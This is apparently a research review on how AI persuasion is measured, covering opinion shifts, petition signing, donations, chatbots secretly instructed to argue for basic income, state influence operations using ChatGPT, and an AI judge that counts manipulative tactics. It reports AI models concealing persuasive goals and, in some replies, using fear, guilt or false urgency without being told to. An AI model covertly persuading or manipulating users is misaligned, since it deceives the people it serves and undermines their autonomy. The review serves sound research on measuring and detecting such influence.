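The unit also affects how large a result sounds. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. That equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are). The shift was also ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion in their eight-week trial.

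The measured effect also depends on who takes part, because people who already agree have little room to move up. In the 2025 study, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. A study that recruited only opponents would therefore make the same model look much more persuasive.

### What can distort the score

These experiments pay participants for their attention. In the 2025 study, participants received a fixed fee and could stop after two rounds of messages, but on average they continued for seven rounds and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement. It shows that people already doing a paid survey will keep chatting, but not that anyone would start such a conversation unpaid. The researchers say that people's willingness to start one is perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion in practice.

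Participants who answer the same question before and after hearing an argument can also easily guess what the researchers are testing, and may change their answers to be helpful. Psychologists call cues that reveal a study's purpose "demand characteristics". A control group that hears no argument doesn't remove the problem, because its members have no reason to think that anyone wants them to change their answers.

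*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis didn't alter the effects. That test predates today's chatbots, and people may feel more pressure to concede after a long, polite conversation. But knowing the purpose can also make people resist. The views of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants moved only about half as far when they had seen the chatbot's instructions.

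Timing is a third source of distortion, because people give their final rating straight after the conversation, when the arguments are fresh and nobody has argued the other side.

### How much of the effect lasts

One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader and contacted the participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations. About two thirds of participants in the three attitude experiments replied.

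| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5–10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

By the follow-up, the AI's effect had shrunk by about 85%, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. This is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points reflect real changes of mind. The other 11 points may have been real changes of mind that faded, or may have been partly politeness, and the follow-up results are consistent with both.

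How much the fading matters depends on when the person acts. A voter persuaded in March may have returned to their earlier view by November. Someone who transfers money to a scammer ten minutes after being persuaded has lost the money, whatever they believe a week later.

### Why facts seemed to matter most

The 2025 study tested what makes a model persuasive. In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or providing facts and evidence. Providing facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the participant added just 0.4 points on average.

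The researchers then counted checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims also changed opinions more (r = 0.76), by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions, and 75% among models whose final training came from commercial developers.

This made information density, the number of checkable claims per conversation, the leading explanation of AI persuasion. The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest, because the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.76 runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers also randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and a model told to use evidence may change its tone and structure too.

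In a stronger test, the 2026 comparison with human persuaders limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The AI then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Even this test changed more than the number of claims, because the messages were also shorter and sent more slowly.

An opinion score doesn't measure whether the persuader's claims were accurate. In the 2025 study, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. In the 2026 comparison, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

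### Counting signatures and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changes in opinion and behaviour go together. The researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most participants talked with a leading AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

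Everyone then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant:

1. said they were willing to sign,
2. went to a separate petition page,
3. entered a first name, last name and email address,
4. agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and
5. clicked the button to sign.

Participants could give up at any point, and those who agreed to sign but didn't finish counted as not signing. This is a much stricter test than asking people whether they would sign. It also resembles entering details on a phishing page, although the page and the cause here were genuine. As in the phishing studies that didn't store passwords, a false name or address could presumably have counted, because the researchers passed the details on without keeping them.

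The conversations affected several kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Effect in 2025 | Effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor, not elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Gave part of their own study bonus to the sponsor | +4.9% of the bonus (8p) | Not measured |
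| Clicked repeatedly to raise money for the sponsor (maximum 100 clicks) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

These signing effects are differences in the share of people who signed, so "percentage points" has its ordinary meaning here. The second experiment used newer models, but it also used strategies designed to produce action and replaced two of the petitions, so the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 doesn't isolate the effect of progress in AI.

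How large an AI's effect appears depends on which behaviour is measured. The same conversations that raised petition signing by 13 percentage points increased donations by only 8p per person, from bonuses of between 50p and £4. In the clicking task, each click raised 3p, so the 2.3 extra clicks were worth about 7p. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. The charity-money results for 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable, because participants in 2025 decided whether to move money they had already raised, while those in 2026 allocated a fixed 25p.

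### Did the same conversations change opinions and behaviour?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether belief change is a good surrogate for signing a petition by comparing effects across conditions, much as cancer researchers have compared them across trials. For each condition, such as one model using one type of prompt, they calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it.

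They found almost no relationship. The intervals below are rough calculations from the published correlations and the number of conditions.

| Experiment | Conditions | People per condition | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | About 430 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| 2026 | 8 | About 1,000 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

These intervals are very wide. Thousands of people took part, but each condition contributes only one point to the correlation, so the second experiment has eight data points. Pooling the two experiments still gives an interval from about −0.4 to 0.5.

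Noise makes a real correlation harder to see. With 1,000 people in a condition, chance can move the signing rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, and the effects of the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points at most, ranging from 16.2 to 23.7. The published test for differences between the strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with an average of about 7 expected from chance alone. This implies that roughly a third of the variation between strategies was noise.

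If the true correlation between the strategies' effects on opinion and on signing were 0.7, an experiment with this much noise and only eight strategies would find a statistically significant correlation about three times in ten. Bethany's phishing emails showed a much clearer correlation between clicks and data entry, partly because their data-entry rates differed about twelvefold.

The paper's abstract accurately reports "no evidence of a correlation" between attitude change and behaviour change. The data can't establish the stronger claim in one of the paper's headings, that the two "are uncorrelated", but they do make a near-perfect correlation unlikely.

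The results for the information strategy are better evidence than the correlation across eight points, because they compare randomly assigned groups directly. In 2025, prompts to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but the two had about the same effect on signing (12 and 13 percentage points). In 2026, the information strategy was again among the best at changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signing. That effect was 16.2 points, about 4 below the average of the other seven (rough 95% interval for the difference, 1 to 7). The researchers planned this comparison in advance for the second experiment.

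Participants' own reports fit this pattern. Conditions in which people felt they had learned more also had larger effects on opinions (r = 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The correlations with signing are affected by the same noise described earlier, so they are weaker evidence than the direct comparison.

A safety test that measured only opinions could make two mistakes. It would rank the information strategy near the top, although every other strategy got more signatures. That mistake is fairly small, since the best strategy, which let the model combine all the others, had only about one and a half times the effect of the worst. The more serious mistake would be to conclude that some strategies did nothing because they had no statistically significant effect on opinions, when all of them raised signing by at least 16 percentage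 points.

The signing effects may be similar partly because every persuasive model had the same basic instruction, to get the person to sign. Several minutes of encouragement towards one specific act may produce most of the effect, whatever arguments come with it. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a polite request to sign without any arguments.

### An older review that points the other way

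Research on ordinary persuasive messages gives a more favourable view of opinion measures. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, reviewed 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message to see whether campaign designers can choose between two versions without measuring behaviour. He found that the versions' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and concluded that intentions were an especially good guide.

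The petition study cites O'Keefe's review among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour "do not always correspond". This is a strange citation, because his main conclusion is that the two usually correspond well enough to choose between messages.

O'Keefe's review covers far more comparisons, so it should count for more as a general guide to persuasive messages. It may not apply to long conversations in which an AI adapts to each person and asks for an immediate action. Average agreement across many studies can also hide exceptions, and the information strategy may be one. The two sets of results are compatible if opinion change usually predicts which strategy leads to more action, but sometimes fails to do so for a strategy that informs people without prompting them to act.

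O'Keefe's best predictor was intention, whereas the petition study compared signing with support for the petition and its sponsor. A person can strongly support a petition and have no intention of giving an organisation their email address. The researchers did ask people whether they wished to sign before sending them to the petition page. Comparing the effects on that answer with the effects on completed signatures would test O'Keefe's claim directly, using existing data from the experiment.

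### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the gap between the effects on opinions and on petition signing by distinguishing persuasion, which changes what someone thinks, from mobilisation, which gets a person who already agrees to act. In their data, opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who had.

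This could leave the two measures unrelated. In an invented example, two strategies each reach 500 supporters and 500 unconvinced people, who rate a petition from 1 to 7.

| | Facts about the issue | Help with making a plan to act |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change among the unconvinced | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Opinion change among supporters | 0 | 0 |
| **Average opinion change** | **+0.5** | **+0.1** |
| Extra signatures from the unconvinced | 10 | 10 |
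| Extra signatures from supporters | 100 | 200 |
| **Total extra signatures** | **110** | **210** |

The facts changed opinions five times as much but produced about half as many signatures. The unconvinced people whose opinions moved from 2 to 3 still didn't like the petition enough to sign it, and the supporters who signed didn't need to change their minds.

Part of the pattern may be due to a ceiling on the rating scale. The researchers defined supporters as people who had rated their agreement above 5 out of 7, so their ratings could rise by only a point or so. The researchers checked for this and concluded that the ceiling didn't explain the difference. However, the analysis by prior support was exploratory, and a support scale doesn't measure whether someone has become more determined to act on a view they already hold.

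If the account is right, studies of opinion change will miss people who can be persuaded to act without changing their beliefs. This group matters for fraud as well as politics. For example, a scammer only has to get someone who already wants to invest in cryptocurrency to send money today, and a survey about attitudes to cryptocurrency would record no change.

### AI against debaters and professional canvassers

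The 2026 comparison with human persuaders provides a baseline that many AI studies lack. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had text conversations about a UK policy or a charity with an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, each at least a semifinalist in a major international competition. They chose the policy topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

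| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Online workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The lead in the last row is over the AI in the same experiment, so the two columns don't add up to the same total as in the other rows.)

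The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They were still less persuasive than the AI afterwards, and matched it only when it had to write at human length and speed. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes largely from how much it can write. The gap might be smaller in a spoken conversation, where people can't take in 300 words at once.

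The researchers also reported how many people changed sides, which is easier to interpret than an average shift. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. Some people near the middle of the scale would probably have switched without any persuasion, so the differences between these percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

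The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, but that ratio is less certain than the difference of 14.7p. The canvassers' effect has a 95% interval of 1.5p to 11.6p, so even with the AI's lead fixed at 14.7p, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 11. The ratio also depends on what a study counts as success. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave about 13p more each, so counting only donors would have missed much of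 the AI's advantage.

The AI was more effective than the canvassers at changing both opinions and behaviour. On opinions it was not quite twice as effective, so a study that measured only opinions would have ranked the two correctly but underestimated the AI's advantage on behaviour. This is only a weak test of opinion as a surrogate for behaviour, because the two experiments differed in more than the outcome. The AI used facts about policy in the opinion experiment and facts about what a donation achieves in the donation experiment, which used just one model.

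About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. Save the Children kept the first donations, so a one-off action can have lasting results even when the motivation for it has gone.

### Small, legal and often good actions

Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are real actions, but the stakes are low. The donors were giving away money they had only just received, and the most anyone could give was £1. People may be much more careful when their savings are at stake. A scammer can also keep trying for weeks, so the effects of the seven-minute petition conversations aren't an upper limit.

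The actions were also legal, and many participants were probably glad to have taken them. A person who gives 50p to a children's charity hasn't been harmed, even if an AI talked them into it. These experiments therefore measure influence rather than harm. Whether the influence was manipulative is a separate question, and the AI in the petition study did conceal its goal.

Researchers can get somewhat closer to measuring harm by checking whether people regret what they did. After their book-shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. They then revealed which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been trying to do, and offered the choice again. Among people whose chatbot had promoted books, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Some of that fall may come from asking twice, since the share also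 fell slightly among people whose chatbot had described the books neutrally.

Researchers running a petition experiment could tell people about the AI's hidden instructions and then offer to withdraw their signatures. The number who accepted would measure unwanted influence better than the number who signed.

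## How often persuasion reaches people outside an experiment

In most of the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot about a chosen subject, so nearly everyone in the persuasion group heard the argument. A phishing study that included only people who opened the email would have the same limitation. It could show how well the email worked on its readers, but not how many of a company's staff would fall for it.

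Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide political persuasion into two steps. A voter has to receive a message before deciding whether to accept it. Most AI experiments guarantee the first step and measure the second, but an estimate for a whole population needs both:

**average effect on everyone = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it**

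In an experiment, the left-hand side is an intention-to-treat effect, like the one in the San Diego training trial, so it includes people whose persuasive chatbot never raised the subject.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues measured this effect in something close to everyday use. They built their own chatbot platform, emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and let those who joined use an ordinary assistant for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

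| Group | People | Eight weeks of use | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion | 1,422 | Chatbot with secret instructions | A neutral subject |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary chatbot | Argued against the person's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary chatbot | A neutral subject |

The subject was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. Under its secret instructions, the chatbot could argue against the person's view at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up easily in conversations about jobs, money or AI.

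Hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. When the researchers treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes-or-no vote, hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21.

The evidence that hidden persuasion had any effect is weak. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and from −1.6 to 3.7 points on the yes-or-no question. The main result is statistically significant because the researchers planned a one-sided test (p = 0.025), and a two-sided test would give p of about 0.05. The evidence that the effect was small is much stronger, since even 0.069 standard deviations is only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

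### How much of the gap is missing exposure

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered basic income. The chatbot had raised it in about 3.4% of their conversations.

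If the secret instructions had no effect on people who never encountered the subject, dividing by the share who did gives the average effect on the rest:

**0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations**

Velez and colleagues get a slightly higher figure, 0.068, because they count only people whose chatbot argued its assigned side, and some chatbots mentioned basic income without doing so. Among people who answered the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share who got the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the researchers divide by 0.51.

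| Effect of hidden persuasion | Standard deviations | Compared with one open conversation (0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| Per person assigned | 0.034 | 9% |
| Per person who met the subject | 0.057 | 16% |
| Per person who got the intended argument | 0.068 | 19% |

Missing exposure therefore explains little of the gap. The open conversation's effect was larger by 0.326 standard deviations, and correcting for exposure reduces that difference by 0.023 (7%), or by 0.034 (10%) with the researchers' own figure.

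The same arithmetic can mislead when the exposure rate comes from one setting and the survey result from another. If 60% of users were expected to encounter the subject, and a conversation moves opinions by 0.36, the predicted average effect would be about 0.22, more than six times the effect the researchers found.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how brief and subtle the mentions were. The sentences naming basic income had a median total of 54 words in a hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. The models' ability to persuade does not explain the gap, because in a separate test before launch, both of the platform's models moved opinions by more than half a standard deviation when people discussed basic income with them directly.

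An earlier trial on the same platform helps separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of brevity. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, so a hidden instruction can have a noticeable effect when the topic is certain to come up and the chatbot can argue at length. The 0.17 isn't directly comparable with 0.034 and 0.36 because the topics and comparison groups differed.

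Timing probably matters too. People in the open group gave their final answers right after the conversation, while people in the hidden group might have last seen the chatbot mention basic income weeks earlier. The researchers analyzed people whose messages in the 24 hours before the final survey had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income. For them, the estimated effect per person who got the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people may use the chatbot differently from others, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, but the result fits other studies in which persuasion faded over time.

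Velez and colleagues also report that having a greater number of persuasive conversations didn't increase the effect. They used each person's conversations from before the treatment to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. The third with the highest predictions averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the lowest averaged 0.78, with no detectable difference in effect. This is weak evidence, because if the effect were proportional to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, which is too small a difference for the experiment to detect reliably.

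### A small effect on many people

A company that secretly changed its chatbot's instructions could reach every user at almost no extra cost. If 10 million voters used the chatbot and the 1-point estimate held for them, support for the policy would shift by 100,000 people in the intended direction. But the interval around that estimate runs from a shift of 160,000 people in the opposite direction to 370,000 in the intended one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter in a close election.

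The experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers paid people to keep using the chatbot and picked a subject that comes up unusually often. Abortion came up in just 0.04% of conversations on the platform. People in the hidden-persuasion group had about 65 conversations each, so at that rate only about one person in 40 would have discussed abortion at all. Elections also come up rarely. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

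Other features of the study may have led it to underestimate the effect. The instruction to the chatbot was deliberately restrained, and a company could also train a model to persuade or give it biased sources. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. However, people would notice a bolder chatbot more easily. They rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one for "trying to persuade" them, compared with 0.13 for hidden persuasion.

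The experiment covered only one policy. It measured only opinions, so it can't show whether anyone would have signed a petition or donated, as people did in the petition study. It also can't show how long the effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later after finding so small an effect.

### The cost of getting someone to talk

A political campaign doesn't own a popular chatbot, so it has to pay to bring people into a conversation. Chen and colleagues estimated that cost and compared it with the cost of advertising.

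Two initial survey experiments included more than 10,000 people in total. In the first, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive on college fees for immigrants without legal status. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. In the second, which covered three policies, a newer model was no more persuasive than real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

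The researchers then calculated

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ effect of one exposure**

For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people:

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Adverts on Meta's platforms, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site where people take paid surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

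Each figure in the last column is the cost of a conversation divided by the 5-point effect. Showing someone an unskippable YouTube advert costs about 5 cents, and Chen and colleagues put the cost per persuaded voter at $100, so the chatbot looks cheaper.

That result depends on treating the two methods differently. The researchers assumed that a real advert would have only 1% of its effect in the survey, where people had to watch and had instructions to pay attention. They assumed that the chatbot would keep 100%. The 1% was the lowest answer from a panel of 12 experts, whose median answer was 14% and highest was 60%. Here are the costs if both methods keep the same share:

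| Share of the survey effect that survives | Adverts | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–$120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

The published comparison takes the adverts' cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. Within the same row, the chatbot costs about 50 to 75 times as much per persuaded voter, because an advert costs 5 cents to show and a conversation costs at least $2.39. People who choose to talk with a chatbot may well keep more of the effect than people waiting for a video to start. But if adverts keep 14% of their effect, even a chatbot that keeps all of its effect would cost about seven to ten times as much per persuaded voter.

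Chen and colleagues describe the exercise as setting bounds and say they may be overstating the chatbot's effect. Their $48 to $74 is best read as the most favourable case for the chatbot. They chose a low figure for adverts because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but the same reasons would justify a lower estimate of the chatbot's effect.

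The cost per persuaded voter also depends on what counts as an exposure. The researchers counted a conversation if the person wrote at least one message, although a typical participant in the surveys wrote four. In the paid Meta campaign, 102 people wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. Counting only those 73 people raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73. The word "voter" could mislead, because the outcome was stated support for a policy a month later and nobody observed a vote.

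Chatbots were also harder to scale up. The paid Meta adverts reached 8,253 people, and fewer than 1% of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters, if the 5-point effect held for everyone who had one of these conversations.

### Reach against persuasiveness

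Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers spend too much effort on how much a message persuades each person. He writes that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones.

In an invented example, a typical message reaches 10,000 people and changes the minds of 1% of them:

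| Message | People reached | Minds changed per 100 people | Total minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Five times as persuasive | 10,000 | 5 | 500 |
| Seen by 100 times as many people | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

A laboratory that tested only the effect per person would worry most about the second message and might never notice the third.

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, getting the intended argument to everyone would only have doubled the average effect, whereas a single open conversation had ten times the effect. This appears to conflict with Tappin's argument, but all the participants already used the chatbot, while Tappin is comparing content whose audiences differ enormously in size. The number of people who use a chatbot can vary by far more than a factor of ten.

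His argument is strongest for mass opinion, where a small shift in a large population can matter. It is less useful for investment fraud, where a few victims may account for most of the loss.

AI could also change exposure by making it easy to produce huge amounts of content. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still see little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. This forecast would need revising if people began to get much of their news from chatbots.

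### What followers and views can show

Influence operations are covert campaigns to sway public opinion or politics. Unlike researchers who run experiments, those who track these campaigns can often see how far a message spread, but they rarely have a control group or know what the audience believed beforehand.

An account's follower count can be misleading. In one operation that OpenAI investigated, the only account with a substantial following had 17,000 followers on X. It was created in 2014 under a different name, posted for three days and then went silent until mid-2024. OpenAI notes that this is typical of accounts that have been taken over and reused, so the followers may never have chosen to follow the operation. A view count, like a recorded email open, doesn't show that anyone read or believed the message.

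The effort behind an operation is also a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a self-styled "expert community" with a website of copied academic work and an index that praised Russia, but it appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed a way to compare operations in real time using only what outsiders can see. His 2020 scale has six categories:

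| Category | What the operation has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Spread within one community on one platform |
| 2 | Spread to several communities on one platform, or within one community across several platforms |
| 3 | Spread to several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Got mainstream media to amplify it |
| 5 | Got celebrities, politicians or other prominent people to amplify it |
| 6 | Triggered a policy response or other concrete action, or included a call for violence |

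The research institute Brookings, which published the scale, says it lets analysts gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. This makes it practical, but only part of Category 6, the top category, covers real-world results. The other part covers content that calls for violence, so an operation could reach this category even if nobody acted on the call.

The numbers are also ranks, so Category 4 doesn't mean twice the impact of Category 2. A false story that a newspaper prints for 5,000 readers would rank above one that a million people see on social media. That order may be right if readers trust the newspaper more, but it is built into the scale, and using the scale doesn't test it.

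### A Category 5 operation

In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five influence operations that had used its models. None scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that the company rated Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

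Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises the evidence on an operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators also claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the regional education authority. In the email, they told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard with hostility. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

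This is good evidence that the story spread. It doesn't show how many Peruvians or Poles thought worse of Ukraine as a result, or whether those who did had already disliked it. We can't settle this from the operators' own reports, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warns that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

The rating also doesn't measure how persuasive ChatGPT is. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign material. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that they used it for fake leaked documents, but that much of the research centre's published material appeared to be the employees' own work.

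OpenAI gave the Iranian operation in the same report two ratings. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven false names, and almost 100 of the articles appeared in small and medium-sized online outlets. OpenAI rated this work Category 4 and the operators' social media comments, which drew little engagement, Category 2. OpenAI says that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Persuading one editor can apparently extend an operation's reach more than posting many comments.

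### Influence that never goes viral

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works for campaigns that try to go viral but can miss those that build relationships. Its example is a commercial service that Anthropic found using Claude to run fake social media personas for clients. A persona that spends months earning the trust of a small group might change more minds than a widely shared post, yet stay in Category 1.

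Secret instructions in a popular chatbot would be even harder to rank. The arguments would appear only in private conversations on one platform, so the operation might rank no higher than Category 2 even if it reached millions of people. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect such instructions by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political. Such an audit would show what the chatbot says when a subject comes up. Estimating the effect on the public would also require the company's records of how often the subject comes up, and an experiment measuring how much those answers change people's views.

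## Manipulative tactics, simulated targets and safety thresholds

Before the public has used a model, an AI company has to decide whether to release it. It can run an experiment with paid participants, or it can score only the model's behavior, such as how often its messages appeal to the user's fear or shame.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both the rate of manipulative tactics ("propensity") and the effect on participants ("efficacy") in their study of 10,101 people. They use propensity as a proxy for process harm, the wrong that manipulation does even when it fails, and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm.

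They also give two practical reasons for scoring conduct: developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release, and if tactics turned out to predict results, counting tactics could replace some experiments with people. Propensity would then be a surrogate outcome, but their own data give little support for this idea.

### Eight tactics and an AI judge

Participants talked to one of two versions of Gemini 3 Pro or, in the control group, turned over information cards. Both versions had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The first was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts, while the second was explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics.

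The researchers looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- vilifying or scapegoating a group of people
- making someone doubt the people and institutions around them
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model read the replies from the public policy conversations and flagged any that contained a manipulative tactic. It flagged 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% from the version told only to win people over. So the model sometimes manipulated people without being told to, but the 8.8% is not an estimate for ordinary use because the model still had instructions to persuade.

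These are shares of replies, and each conversation had at least five replies. If every reply had the same independent chance of containing a tactic, at least one tactic would appear in 37% of five-reply conversations with the goal-only version and 84% with the other version. The true shares are probably lower, because tactics are likely to cluster in some conversations.

The judge agreed with experts 95% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with lay labellers only 57% of the time. Experts then labelled a small number of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the lay labellers scored −0.05. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned something closer to the expert view, and they may be right, though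 0.15 is still very poor agreement.

False alarms could matter a lot when real cases are uncommon. If the judge wrongly flagged each tactic in 0.5% of innocent replies, checking for eight tactics would flag about 4% of them. The judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model just had to help someone reach a decision, which suggests that the false alarm rate was lower than 4%. Most of the 8.8% is therefore probably not false alarms, if the judge makes errors at a similar rate in real conversations.

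### More tactics, similar results

In the policy experiment, the version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but its results did not differ significantly on any of the four outcome measures. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses these tactics doesn't reliably predict how well it manipulates people, and that researchers should measure both.

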